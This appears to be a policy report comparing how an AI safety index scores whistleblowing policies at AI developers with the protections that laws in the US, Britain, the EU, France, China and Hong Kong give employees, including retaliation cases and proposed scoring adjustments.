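A change in an item's mark doesn't always mean that the company changed. The Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI 10 for anonymous two-way reporting in December 2025 and 0 in July 2026, though OpenAI gave the same survey answer about anonymity both times. The rise in OpenAI's marks for prompt acknowledgement and feedback, from 0 to 10, was justified because it reported no deadlines in 2025 but in 2026 reported acknowledging reports within seven days and sending updates within 30.

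The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that Koch runs, has another rating that is easy to confuse with this one. It measures how much companies publish about their whistleblowing systems and the outcomes, not how good the systems are.

### Why a written policy matters so much in the United States

Most American employees work "at will", meaning the employer can dismiss them at any time for almost any reason, or for none. The main exceptions are reasons that a statute forbids, such as race or certain kinds of whistleblowing. A French employer needs a real and serious cause to dismiss an employee, so an engineer in France has some protection even without a whistleblower law. An engineer in the United States has little unless such a law applies or the company has bound itself by a policy or contract.

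Whistleblower laws often apply only to reports of lawbreaking. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that such laws did not help them, because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that one signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI, although refusing put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

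Equity gives an AI company unusual power over its staff. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. American whistleblower laws seldom mention equity, so an employee cannot be sure of recovering it after a retaliatory dismissal. Many employees also hold visas that depend on their jobs, and if they are fired they may have to leave the country before a court hears their case.

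Some American courts give less protection to "duty speech", meaning reports that employees make as part of their jobs. This is a further problem for safety researchers, whose work includes reporting dangers. A company could argue that a tester who warned about a model was only doing their job.

A written policy can fill many of these gaps by covering contractors, vested shares and conduct that is dangerous but legal. But it may not be enforceable. Many American employers state in their handbooks that a policy is not a contract, and an employee may then be unable to sue over a broken promise. A scorer should look for such a disclaimer, which none of the 29 items covers.

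### What the laws cover

| Law | Who may report | What they may report | To whom | Must the company have a channel? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, general law | Any employee | Suspected breaches of law | Public authorities, managers, colleagues who can investigate | No |
| California, SB 53 | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | Catastrophic dangers, breaches of the Act | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, certain colleagues | Yes, at large developers |
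| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53, and the state emergency agency | Yes, at large developers |
| New York, general law | Employees, former employees, some contractors | Suspected breaches of law, dangers to public health or safety | Public authorities, managers | No |
| Britain | Employees and many other workers | Breaches of law, dangers to health or safety, environmental damage, cover-ups | Employer, listed authorities, the press under strict conditions | Not in most industries |
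| EU Directive | Workers, contractors, shareholders, suppliers, former staff, applicants | Breaches of EU law in listed fields | Employer, authorities, the public under conditions | Yes, from 50 workers |
| France | As in the Directive | Also threats or harm to the public interest | As in the Directive | Yes, from 50 workers |

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026 to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its strictest duties apply to "large" developers, which together with their affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The text published by FindLaw forbids developers from retaliating against a covered employee, or using a contract to prevent a report, if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk.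 The same protection applies to reports that the company has broken the Act.

A large developer must also provide an anonymous internal channel. It must send monthly updates on the investigation to the person who made the report, and share reports and responses with its directors every quarter, leaving out any director accused in a report. If the employee sues and shows that the report contributed to the company's action, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted anyway.

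A catastrophic risk means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that a cyberattack directed by a human falls outside this definition, however large. An engineer would also have to estimate casualties from a risk that nobody has seen before, which could easily discourage reporting.

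The definition of a covered employee is unclear too. It includes anyone responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents, which could mean a small safety team or everyone who works on information security. California's general law still lets other employees report breaches of the Act, including a misleading public statement about a model's risks or a company's failure to follow its own safety framework. These reports are useful because employees can prove a broken rule more easily than a future catastrophe.

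SB 53 does not protect contractors, although AI companies often use them to test models. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists the removal of contractors among the amendments to the bill. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which is trivial for a company with revenue in the billions, so damages from a lawsuit are the more serious deterrent.

A scorer also has to check whether the law covers a developer. According to LawAI, as of 26 January 2026 OpenAI and xAI were the only developers publicly known to have passed the computing threshold, and only OpenAI was known to be large. xAI's sale to SpaceX the next month probably made it large too, because SpaceX's revenue now counts toward xAI's.

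**Illinois.** The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) copies most of California's whistleblower section, including the anonymous channel and the monthly updates. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Act itself gives employees no new right to sue and lacks California's provisions on the burden of proof and legal fees. But LegiScan's *IL SB0315* shows that the bill also amended the state's general Whistleblower Act to cover reports about breaches of the new law, so an employee would probably sue under that statute.

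**New York.** The original RAISE Act, New York's law on advanced AI, protected employees and contractors who reported safety concerns. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026 has no whistleblower section, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Staff still have some protection under the state's general whistleblower law, which covers substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. LawAI notes that a danger to one person can be enough. In that respect the law is better than SB 53, but it does not require companies to have an anonymous reporting channel.

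No US federal statute specifically protects private-sector employees who report AI dangers. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud on shareholders. At a listed AI developer, this helps only employees who suspect the company of misleading its investors, for example about a model's risks.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill introduced in the Senate in May 2025, would go much further. It would protect employees and contractors who tell a federal authority, Congress or their employer about a substantial and specific danger from AI to public safety, public health or national security. According to Longterm Wiki, the bill had six co-sponsors from both parties and a companion in the House. In August 2026, Sayidali and colleagues urged Congress to strengthen the proposals before it. Congress had still passed no such law by then, and a pending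 bill should earn no points.

**Britain.** Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so many of its staff rely on the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998. The Act protects a worker who reasonably believes that a disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show, for instance, a breach of a legal obligation or a danger to anyone's health or safety, whether or not the danger is illegal. Dismissing someone mainly because of such a disclosure is automatically unfair. This protection applies from the first day of the job, and compensation is not capped. An agreement is void if it would prevent a protected disclosure.

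Workers can report to their employer or to an authority on an official list. At the end of 2025 the list included the data protection and communications regulators, but not the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. Going to the press is much riskier because the worker must believe the allegation is substantially true, must not act for personal gain, and normally needs a further reason, such as an earlier report that the employer ignored. The Act does not require an AI company to have a reporting channel or answer reports by a deadline, so DeepMind's staff depend on Google's policy for both.

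### The EU Directive, French law and the AI Act

Directive 2019/1937 is much closer to a complete whistleblowing policy than any American statute. A company with at least 50 workers must set up a confidential reporting channel and put an impartial person or department in charge of following up reports. The company must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months of acknowledging it. Companies with fewer than 250 workers may share the staff and systems for handling reports.

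Employees don't have to report internally first, and can go directly to a public authority. The Directive also protects public disclosure, meaning telling the press or the public, in several situations:

- the authority did not take appropriate action in time
- there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest
- reporting to the authority would probably lead to retaliation or achieve nothing

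Ganz and Koch do not recommend a similar rule for an American AI law, because they consider it unprecedented in the United States. Federal civil servants have some protection of this kind, but employees of private companies generally have none.

Under the Directive, no contract or company policy can waive these rights. If an employee suffers harm after reporting, the employer must prove it had another reason for its action. Each member state decides whether companies must accept anonymous reports.

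The Directive's main weakness for AI is that it covers only breaches of EU law in fields such as product safety, public health and data protection. France went further when it revised its whistleblower law in 2022. Its definition includes a threat or harm to the public interest, so an engineer at Mistral can report a dangerous model without identifying a law that it breaks. The engineer must act in good faith and without direct payment. Obstructing a report can lead to one year in prison, and revealing the whistleblower's identity can lead to two years. The law excludes defence secrets, which could matter for Mistral's military work.

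From 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the Act. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the Act's separate duties for high-risk systems, so a scorer should check in the amended text that Article 87 still applies from 2 August.

In November 2025, the EU's AI Office opened an encrypted online tool that accepts anonymous reports about breaches of the Act. People who used it before August 2026 had to rely on other protections, such as the French definition or the Directive's existing fields.

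A report also has to reach somebody who can act on it. The AI Office belongs to the European Commission, which can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. LawAI found that California's attorney general had no clear mandate to intervene unless the company had broken a law, and that the emergency agency receiving incident reports had no clear power to make a company change anything. California therefore protects employees who warn of a catastrophe but may lack the power to act on their warnings.

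### Mistral's score with French law included

The *AI Safety Index* took several of its 29 items from the Directive, yet Mistral scored 0 on duties that French law imposes. Mistral has about 1,000 employees, far above the threshold of 50. Mistral says on its website that it has a formal whistleblower policy and an anonymous channel, but it has not published the policy.

The Future of Life Institute printed scores of 2 for Mistral's first group of marks and 0.5 overall, but both appear to be wrong. Mistral's marks are 2 for anonymous reporting, 2 for the range of reportable concerns and 0 for everything else, which average 0.5 for the first group and 0.1 overall. Both printed scores match those for Alibaba in the next column, so somebody may have copied them across. The printed scores for Google and xAI are also slightly low. Google's is 5.6, but its marks average 5.8, and xAI's is 1.0, but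 its marks average 1.2. xAI's printed score had not changed since December, although five of its marks had.

Twelve items have a close counterpart in the Directive or the French law.

| Item | What the law provides | Case for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Almost the same groups as the item lists | Clear |
| Information on external reporting | The employer must provide it | Clear |
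| Several internal channels | The employer may accept only written or only oral reports | Arguable |
| Confidentiality | Required, with criminal penalties in France | Clear |
| Disclosure to the press | Protected in nearly the same situations | Clear |
| List of prohibited retaliation | The law has a list, but the policy need not repeat it | Arguable |
| Exceptions to confidentiality agreements | Nobody can sign these rights away | Clear |
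| Reasonable belief | Enough for protection | Clear |
| Impartial recipient | Required, but with no link to the board | Arguable |
| Acknowledgement in seven days | Required, though France counts working days | Clear |
| Feedback in three months | Required | Clear |
| Data retention policy | No longer than necessary, with no fixed period | Arguable |

With full marks on all twelve items, Mistral averages 4.25 for channels, 7.14 for protection, 6 for investigation, 2 for system governance and 0 for AI-specific provisions, which gives an overall score of 3.9. Half marks for the four arguable items would lower the overall score to 3.2, and no marks for them would lower it to 2.5. Crediting a thirteenth item would also be defensible, because French employers must keep the procedure permanently accessible to the people who can use it. With full marks on all thirteen, the overall score would be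 4.1.

Even the lowest of these results is 25 times the 0.1 that Mistral's marks produce. The 0 for acknowledging reports, for example, leaves out a Mistral employee's legal right to a prompt reply. That right is more than Anthropic's published policy offers, according to the Institute's marks.

But a legal duty does not prove that the company has complied. Mistral could have a poor procedure, or one that its staff have never heard of, and would still get all twelve credits. The Directive also does not cover some of the best items, such as a right of appeal or monitoring for later retaliation. A scorer should therefore keep the policy score and print the legal baseline beside it, meaning the protection that local law gives staff regardless of the policy. Mistral could raise its policy score by showing the procedure to the scorer. The EU Code of Practice, which Mistral has signed, gives publishing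 the policy on the company's website as an example of a healthy risk culture.

### The same rule for American companies

If Mistral gets credit for French law, American companies should get credit for SB 53. Nine items have a close counterpart in that Act. Five are information on external reporting, anonymous two-way reporting, feedback within three months, exceptions to confidentiality agreements, and protection for reports based on reasonable belief. The other four are the AI-specific items, which match because the Act covers breaches of a safety framework, misleading statements about risk, and reports to public authorities.

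The table gives full credit for these nine items and assumes that all five American companies now count as large developers.

| Company | Printed score | Average of its marks | With local law credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5.4 | 5.4 | 6.6 |
| Google | 5.6 | 5.8 | 6.4 |
| Meta | 4.7 | 4.7 | 6.2 |
| Anthropic | 5.7 | 5.7 | 6.1 |
| xAI | 1.0 | 1.2 | 4.3 |
| Mistral | 0.5 | 0.1 | 3.9, or 5.4 with Article 87 |

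Mistral's second figure adds credit for three of the four AI-specific items. Under Article 87, its staff can report poor management of serious risks or misleading information about them, and can take these reports to the AI Office. Mistral gets no credit for the fourth item, protection for reporting breaches of a safety framework, because it has not published a framework. The July 2026 edition used evidence up to 3 June, so 3.9 is the fairer figure to compare with it.

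Crediting the law reduces the gap between OpenAI and Mistral from 5.3 points to 1.2. Anthropic drops from first place in the printed scores to fourth among the American companies, because its policy already covered most of what California requires, so the law adds little to its score. The adjusted ranking is a more accurate estimate of employees' protection than the printed one, though it would be an unfair judgment of Anthropic's effort, and differences of a few tenths are too small to mean much.

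The credits for SB 53 are arguable too. Only covered employees are entitled to the notice about external reporting and the anonymous channel, and contractors get none of the nine. A strict scorer who halves the doubtful French credits should halve these too.

Policy and law are also harder to separate than the table suggests. OpenAI updated its policy on 12 January 2026, less than two weeks after SB 53 took effect, and the 30-day updates it now promises closely match the monthly updates the Act requires. If California's law prompted the change, the *AI Safety Index* gave OpenAI credit for obeying it while giving Mistral none for a similar duty under French law. A scorer who reads the criteria literally could defend this because OpenAI published its promise, but that is a reason to score publication under the existing transparency criterion.

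The legal baseline depends on where an employee works, not on where the company has its headquarters. SB 53 does not cover a DeepMind researcher whose contract is under English law, and an American company with 50 workers in its French subsidiary has the same duties there as a French company. A scorer who wants a single baseline for a laboratory should use the law that covers most of its research staff and name any large group that law does not cover.

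### When the record and the policy disagree

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that the whistleblowing records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba were inconsistent with their policies. The strength of the evidence varies considerably among the American companies.

Meta's case is the best documented. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, wrote a critical memoir, *Careless People*. Meta went to arbitration, claiming the book violated a non-disparagement agreement she had signed when she left. An emergency ruling forbids her to promote the book or disparage the company, with a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. By June 2026 her lawyer was saying he could not promote the book either.

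Nobody disputes that Meta enforced the agreement, so a scorer can count this against the company without deciding whether the memoir is accurate. Meta had scored 10 for its ban on retaliation but 0 for exceptions to non-disparagement agreements. That zero was a warning sign, but the overall score of 4.7 obscures it. SB 53 would probably not have helped Wynn-Williams, because it protects reports to authorities and to certain people in the company, not books. Even in France, she would have needed to show that her disclosures met the conditions for going public.

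Anthropic renounced non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements in July 2024, and the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) found no publicly reported retaliation at the company since the previous edition. A public promise like this is useful evidence because former employees can contradict it if the company breaks it.

OpenAI's firing of Ryan Beiermeister in January 2026 is much harder to judge. Beiermeister, a senior safety executive, had opposed a planned feature that would let ChatGPT produce erotica, and had raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI fired her within weeks, citing sexual discrimination against a male colleague. She denies the discrimination, and OpenAI says her objections played no part in the firing. Sayidali and colleagues observe that almost nobody in her position could prove retaliation.

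Her objections would probably not have counted as warnings of a catastrophic risk under SB 53. California's general law might have protected her if she had reasonable cause to believe that the feature was illegal. For some protected reports, California also presumes retaliation if the employer acts against the employee within 90 days of the report, and Ganz and Koch want AI laws to include the same presumption. The presumption would require OpenAI to produce evidence for its explanation, but it would not settle who is right. Without a ruling or documents, a scorer should enter "not known" for retaliation and describe the case in a note.

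OpenAI's earlier pressure on departing staff such as Kokotajlo is firmer evidence. The company has since told the Institute that its confidentiality clauses no longer restrict reports inside the company or to regulators, and that it uses non-disparagement clauses only in specific mutual agreements. Under the Institute's guidance, evidence from the past 24 months counts twice as much as older cases, so the spring 2024 dispute should now count for less than the current rules.

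The cases in Google's entry vary in their value as evidence. Victoria Woodall, a senior sales employee in Britain, told an employment tribunal that Google had retaliated against her after she reported a manager's sexual remarks to clients. The judge dismissed all three of her claims, including the whistleblowing claim, so the case should not lower Google's score. A former Google Cloud director sued in Florida in November 2025, alleging that his supervisor had blacklisted him for reporting misconduct. Neither case concerned AI safety, but both could show something about how Google treats complaints.

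The case that comes closest to being about safety involves an AI engineer at DeepMind, who claims that Google unfairly dismissed him after he protested against its military AI work for Israel. Google disputes his account. British law may not treat a protest as a protected disclosure, so he could have a good claim for unfair dismissal without legally counting as a whistleblower. A safety index can still reasonably include the case, because its criterion also covers how leaders treat dissent, but it should record the case under dissent and mark the outcome as pending.

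A scorer can treat all these cases consistently by recording who established the facts:

| Evidence | Effect on the record score |
|---|---|
| A final ruling, or conduct that the company admits | Counts in full |
| A disputed allegation or pending claim | "Not known", with a note |
| A claim that a court dismissed | No deduction |
| No reported cases | "Not known", unless there is evidence that reports reach somebody and get a response |

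The last row applies to Mistral. Evidence that its system works could include the number of reports it received in a year, what became of them, and a survey of whether staff trust the channel. Some large companies outside AI, including Siemens and Volkswagen, publish such figures.

California's attorney general must begin publishing yearly summaries of whistleblower reports by 1 January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. The summaries may not name companies, but they should show whether employees of AI developers are using the law.

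## Whistleblower protection in China

China has no whistleblower framework for AI and no general statute like the EU Directive. But several Chinese laws forbid employers from punishing staff who report particular problems, and one of them protects employees who warn of dangers that don't involve breaking the law. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute told its reviewers that China "does not have a regulatory framework for protecting whistleblowers", especially for AI safety, which is accurate about AI but too broad as a general statement.

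### What the law protects

| Rule | Date | What staff may report | Protection or reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on reporting official crimes | 2016 | Corruption and abuse of office by state officials | Ban on retaliation, rewards normally up to 200,000 yuan |
| Securities Law, Article 176 | 2020 | Breaches of securities rules | Employer may not end or change the contract in retaliation; rewards |
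| Market regulator's reward rules | 2021 | Serious breaches on food, medicines, product safety and similar matters | Up to 1 million yuan |
| Work Safety Law, Article 54 | 2021 version | Any problem with safety at work | Employer may not dismiss or cut pay; separate rewards up to 300,000 yuan |
| Internal-control standard, Article 43 | 2008 | Fraud and other irregularities | Company must have a hotline and protect those who use it |
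| Labour Contract Law | 2008 | Nothing specific | Dismissal only on listed grounds |

The Work Safety Law comes closest to what an AI engineer would need. Employees may criticise their employer's safety work, report it to the authorities or refuse a dangerous order, without having to identify a broken rule. However, the law is about accidents such as fires and explosions. It would protect someone who reported a fire risk in a developer's data centre, but almost certainly not someone who reported that a model could help a user make a pathogen.

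The other rules apply less directly to AI safety. The Securities Law helps employees who suspect that a company has misled investors, but it mainly governs trading on the mainland, and Z.ai and MiniMax are listed in Hong Kong. The internal-control standard is binding for companies listed on the mainland but only recommended for other large and medium-sized firms. In 2019 the State Council called for rewards and strict protection for insiders who report serious violations or "major hidden risks". That phrase could cover a dangerous model, but the document is policy guidance and does not create a right to sue.

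Most engineers would therefore have to rely on the Labour Contract Law. An employer can dismiss someone only on grounds listed in the law, and has to prove them if the employee contests the dismissal. An employee who wins can ask for the job back or for compensation of two months' pay per year of service. This protects employees more than American at-will employment does, but it doesn't count toward any of the 29 items in the Institute's policy analysis.

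The compensation is small for well-paid staff, because the law counts monthly pay only up to three times the local average. If an engineer earning 100,000 yuan a month loses the job after three years in a city where the average is 12,000, the calculation uses 36,000 yuan a month. The engineer gets 216,000 yuan, or about two months' actual pay. An employer can also dismiss an employee without compensation for seriously breaching company rules, which could include a ban on leaking information or spreading falsehoods.

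China may yet pass a law that closes some of these gaps. According to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, AI legislation was in the national legislature's work plans for 2025 and 2026, but no official draft had appeared.

### The AI complaint channel of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the complaints centre of the CAC, China's internet regulator, announced a special section for reporting problems with AI. The notice, reproduced in 新华网's *中央网信办举报中心开设“涉AI应用乱象举报专区”* (2026), lists 14 kinds of problem, half about AI services and half about content. The service problems include unregistered models, weak safety filters, unsafe training data and poor safety management of open-source models. A DeepSeek engineer who thought the company had published a model's weights without enough testing could reasonably report it as poor safety management of an open-source model.

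People can report by telephone, website, app or social media. The notice addresses internet users in general and does not mention employees, confidentiality, rewards or deadlines. The Data Security Law partly makes up for this by requiring authorities to keep the identity of people who report breaches of that law confidential. Neither text forbids employers from dismissing people who report.

The special section may not last. The CAC opened it to support a four-month campaign that began on 30 April, according to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026). A scorer should therefore check that it is still open. The centre's general hotline is much older and doesn't depend on the campaign. MLex's *Beijing launches public reporting channel for AI misuse oversight* reports that Beijing's internet regulator has also opened a local channel.

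The CAC does act against large developers. The first results of its investigation into AI applications, announced on 6 July, involved Huawei, Alibaba, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Xiyu, the company behind MiniMax, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China's investigation into AI application* (2026). But most of the known penalties concern content. In what appears to be the same campaign, authorities removed or penalised over 5.6 million posts, 49,000 accounts and 2,400 apps, according to the OECD's *China Cracks Down on Harmful AI-Generated Content* (2026).

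An engineer's warning would also be one of many complaints. In April 2026 the CAC's centre handled 453,000 reports about online content, and local offices and websites handled over 16 million more, according to GMT8 Press' *In April of this year, a total of 16.861 million reports* (2026). The centre publishes only totals, with no breakdown by platform or category (*China — CIIRC online-report statistics*). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether anyone at an AI developer has ever used the channel, or what happened if they did.

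### What secrecy law lets staff say

The market regulator's new rules on trade secrets took effect on 1 June 2026. They cover algorithms, code and data, including data from failed experiments if it has commercial value, according to the translation in National Law Review's *China's State Administration for Market Regulation Releases Regulations* (2026). Results from a safety test that a model failed could easily qualify as trade secrets.

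Article 15 lists acts that generally do not infringe a trade secret, including lawful disclosure to a state body to expose illegal acts, safeguard national security or protect the public interest. The law firm Morgan Lewis treats this as whistleblower protection in *With New Regulations, China Modernizes the Administrative Regime to Protect Trade Secrets* (2026), and reads the public interest as a sufficient reason on its own. If that is right, an engineer may give a Chinese regulator evidence that a model is dangerous even if the model is legal. The equivalent exemption in the US Defend Trade Secrets Act covers only suspected breaches of law.

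The exemption covers disclosing a secret but not collecting evidence. Under Article 10, sending files to a private email account or cloud drive without permission counts as obtaining them improperly. An engineer who takes a test report home as proof may therefore have broken the rules before contacting anyone. Article 15 also doesn't stop the employer from dismissing the engineer.

The fines used to range from 10,000 to 200,000 yuan, as Morgan Lewis notes, and now range from 100,000 to 1 million yuan, or up to 5 million in serious cases. Prosecutors received 488 criminal cases involving 1,242 people between January 2023 and June 2026, according to 每经网's *将研究制定关于加强商业秘密保护的意见* (2026). The figures don't show how many of these people, if any, were whistleblowers.

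State-secrets law is stricter than the trade-secret rules and overrides them. The Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised in 2024, covers science and technology as well as defence, and has no exception for disclosures in the public interest. Officials can certify after a disclosure that the information was secret, so an engineer working on a government contract may not know in advance what is safe to mention. In March 2025 The Information reported that some DeepSeek staff had been made to hand in their passports, which suggests how sensitive their knowledge had become.

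| Person or body told | Position under the trade-secret rules | Other risks |
|---|---|---|
| Audit committee | Nothing leaves the company | Dismissal |
| Chinese regulator | Exempt if the purpose qualifies | Dismissal; state secrets need a secure route |
| Hong Kong regulator or exchange | Unclear | Dismissal, and possibly the risks of disclosure abroad |
| Chinese press or social media | Not exempt | Defamation claims, police detention for spreading rumours |
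| Foreign journalist, researcher or regulator | Not exempt | Prison |

Since 2021, illegally supplying trade secrets to anyone abroad has been a separate crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, or more in serious cases. The usual sentence for illegally supplying state secrets or "intelligence", a vaguer category, is five to ten years. A Chinese employee who answered detailed questions from a foreign safety index about failed tests could be taking a serious risk. Graders should not ask staff for such material or mark a company down because its staff won't talk to them.

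### Hong Kong's rule and what Z.ai has disclosed

Under Hong Kong's Corporate Governance Code, listed companies have been expected to have a whistleblowing policy since 2022. Under provision D.2.6, employees, customers and suppliers should be able to raise concerns confidentially and anonymously about improprieties in any matter related to the company. Reports should go to the audit committee or another committee with a majority of independent directors. A company that doesn't comply has to explain why in its annual report. Under another provision, the audit committee should make sure that reports are investigated fairly.

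Provision D.2.6 is well designed for a safety index because it covers "any matter" and keeps executives from controlling the reporting channel. But it doesn't require the company to publish the full policy, set a deadline for answers or compensate a whistleblower. Hong Kong has no general whistleblower statute to supply the missing protection.

The Future of Life Institute found no public whistleblowing policy at Z.ai, which skipped that part of the survey. But Z.ai had disclosed several parts of a reporting system in spring 2026, before the Institute stopped collecting evidence. The system includes an email address for anonymous reports, a promise of protection from retaliation, and a fund that pays cash rewards to people who give their names and supply key evidence. A "Sunshine Management Committee" of senior managers runs the channel, and the board's audit committee oversees the company's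 overall anti-corruption work.

The Institute gave Alibaba and Mistral 2 out of 10 for similar fragments. If Z.ai gets 2 for anonymous reporting, the email channel, scope, the ban on retaliation and the designated recipient, its policy score rises from 0.0 to 0.3, which is still very low but above the 0.1 that Mistral's marks produce. On policy transparency, Z.ai moves from "no transparency" to "fragments public".

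Z.ai's channel has two serious weaknesses for AI safety. Its stated purpose is to fight corruption, so a researcher worried about a model can't be sure the channel covers that concern. And because senior managers run it, a complaint about one of them would go to that manager's close colleagues. Giving the audit committee direct access to the mailbox would fix the second problem and bring the channel into line with the code.

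Z.ai and MiniMax listed in January 2026, so their first required reports on compliance with the code cover 2026 and are due by the end of April 2027. Hong Kong's separate sustainability reporting rules also call for companies to describe their whistleblowing procedures, so MiniMax's sustainability report for 2025 is the first place to look. Scorers can find Z.ai's older filings under its former English name, Knowledge Atlas Technology, which the company dropped in July 2026 (HKEX's *Change of Company English Name* (2026)).

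Alibaba has had a primary listing in Hong Kong since 2024, so the code applies to it too. The Institute scored Alibaba's 2014 code of ethics, so a scorer should ask for the current version.

### Two cases and two empty records

In August 2021 an Alibaba employee accused her manager and a client of sexual assault. She had complained internally without result, so she posted her account on the company's intranet, and it spread across Chinese social media. Alibaba fired the manager, and its chief executive, Daniel Zhang, called the events shameful. In November the company also dismissed the employee, saying she had spread false information and damaged its reputation. According to the Future of Life Institute, it also dismissed ten other employees who had publicised the case, and a vice-president who had resigned over it sued the woman for defamation. In 2022 a court in Jinan sentenced the client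 to 18 months in prison.

The case is good evidence about Alibaba's reporting culture, even though it has nothing to do with AI. The company doesn't dispute that it dismissed her or what reasons it gave, so those facts count in full. A ruling on whether the dismissal was unlawful should take precedence over a scorer's opinion. Alibaba dismissed her even though its code already promised not to retaliate against people who reported violations. Public attention forced Alibaba to act on her complaint within days, but speaking out also gave the company its reason to dismiss her. The case is now five years old, so it should count half as much as recent evidence.

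In early July 2025, an anonymous group calling itself HonestAGI published a statistical analysis on GitHub and argued that one of Huawei's Pangu models was suspiciously similar to Alibaba's Qwen. Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied copying and said it had developed the model independently. Another anonymous author, who claimed to work on Pangu, then posted an account alleging that a team in the lab had presented other companies' models as its own. This person said they feared retaliation.

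Nobody has publicly confirmed who wrote the account or whether it is true, so both the copying and any retaliation are "not known". The *AI Safety Index* doesn't grade Huawei, but the case is useful for judging other Chinese developers because it suggests that detailed claims about a Chinese laboratory can reach the public, at least when they concern rivalry and credit. An insider who wanted attention apparently chose to post anonymously on an American-owned site rather than use any official channel. If an employee wrote the post, Article 15 of the current trade-secret rules would not protect it, because it went to the public and not to a state body.

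The Institute's empty records for DeepSeek and Z.ai are weak evidence that the companies don't retaliate against whistleblowers, because few cases in China would become public even if retaliation were common. Arbitrators hear most labour disputes first and rarely publish their decisions, courts have put far fewer judgments online since 2021, and websites remove posts that officials dislike.

The absence of published cases against a developer is weaker evidence of good treatment where few cases surface. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all developers punish staff who raise concerns. In a country with an open press, perhaps 60% of those developers have a published case against them, as do 10% of the others because of unfounded claims. Finding no published case then raises the probability that a developer doesn't punish such staff from 50% to 69%. Where few cases surface, the figures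 might be only 10% and 2%, and finding no case would raise the probability to just 52%.

The empty record is equally poor evidence that a company has silenced anyone. DeepSeek is small, and its staff may have had little to complain about. At Z.ai, 445 people left in 2025, so many former employees could describe its culture, though they may still owe the company confidentiality. The right entry for both companies is "not known". An anonymous staff survey run by an outside firm would be much better evidence, if it asked only whether people feel able to raise concerns, and not about the models themselves.

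### Which policy items a Chinese company could meet

Most of the 29 items concern promises that a company can make in any country.

| Could a Chinese company meet it? | Items |
|---|---|
| Yes, now (25 items) | All the investigation and system governance items; anonymous reporting, an outside ombudsperson and a separate channel for complaints about executives; confidentiality, a ban on retaliation and later monitoring; reports about breaches of a safety framework, deception and poor risk management; and the remaining items on access and protection |
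| In part (3 items) | Information about external reporting, exceptions to confidentiality agreements, reports to outside AI safety bodies |
| No, for most purposes (1 item) | Protection for disclosure to the press |

A Chinese company could meet the three partial items for reports to Chinese authorities but not for reports to foreign ones. It could promise not to sue or dismiss anyone for disclosing information to the press, but it couldn't stop a prosecution. With full marks for the 25 items, half marks for the three and none for press disclosure, it would score 9.2, far above the top score, Anthropic's 5.7. Chinese law therefore explains very little of the zeros at DeepSeek and Z.ai.

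Chinese law supplies roughly half of two items, exceptions to confidentiality agreements and reports to AI regulators. Crediting these would give DeepSeek a score of about 0.4, compared with 3.9 for Mistral when French law is credited. French law does protect whistleblowers more than Chinese law, but that difference should be counted in the legal baseline.

A promise by a Chinese company can also be more binding than one in an American handbook. Chinese courts may apply company rules if the employer consulted staff before adopting them and made the rules known to staff. A promise in the labour contract is stronger, because the employer normally needs the employee's written consent to change it.

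### Substitutes and score levels

Whistleblower protection is meant to let someone who learns of a danger from a model tell a person able to act on it, without being punished. The levels below apply this standard to the channels available in China.

| Level | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|
| 0, none | No channel covers harm from models. |
| 1, weak | A channel covers it, but staff have only general labour law to protect them. |
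| 2, moderate | The company has also banned retaliation in writing and lets staff hand over test results, but executives run the channel. |
| 3, substantial | As level 2, but reports go to independent directors or a named regulator, and executives can't withdraw the protection alone. |
| 4, strong | As level 3, with published figures on reports and responses. Someone whose warning went unanswered can also go public without risking prison. |

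The CAC's complaint channel is rated level 1, and every developer offering AI services to the Chinese public gets the same credit for it. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba each get a provisional 0 for their own arrangements because none has published a channel that clearly covers harm from models. MiniMax's own arrangements are marked "not known" until a scorer has read its filings.

A protected route to the audit committee is the best substitute for a company listed in Hong Kong. Alongside the ban on retaliation, the company's labour contracts should include a clause such as "Any employee may give the audit committee safety test results, and the company will not treat this as a breach of confidentiality." The company should also provide a secure folder for evidence, so that nobody has to copy files to a private account. This arrangement would reach level 3 if independent directors controlled the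 committee and had the authority to act on a report.

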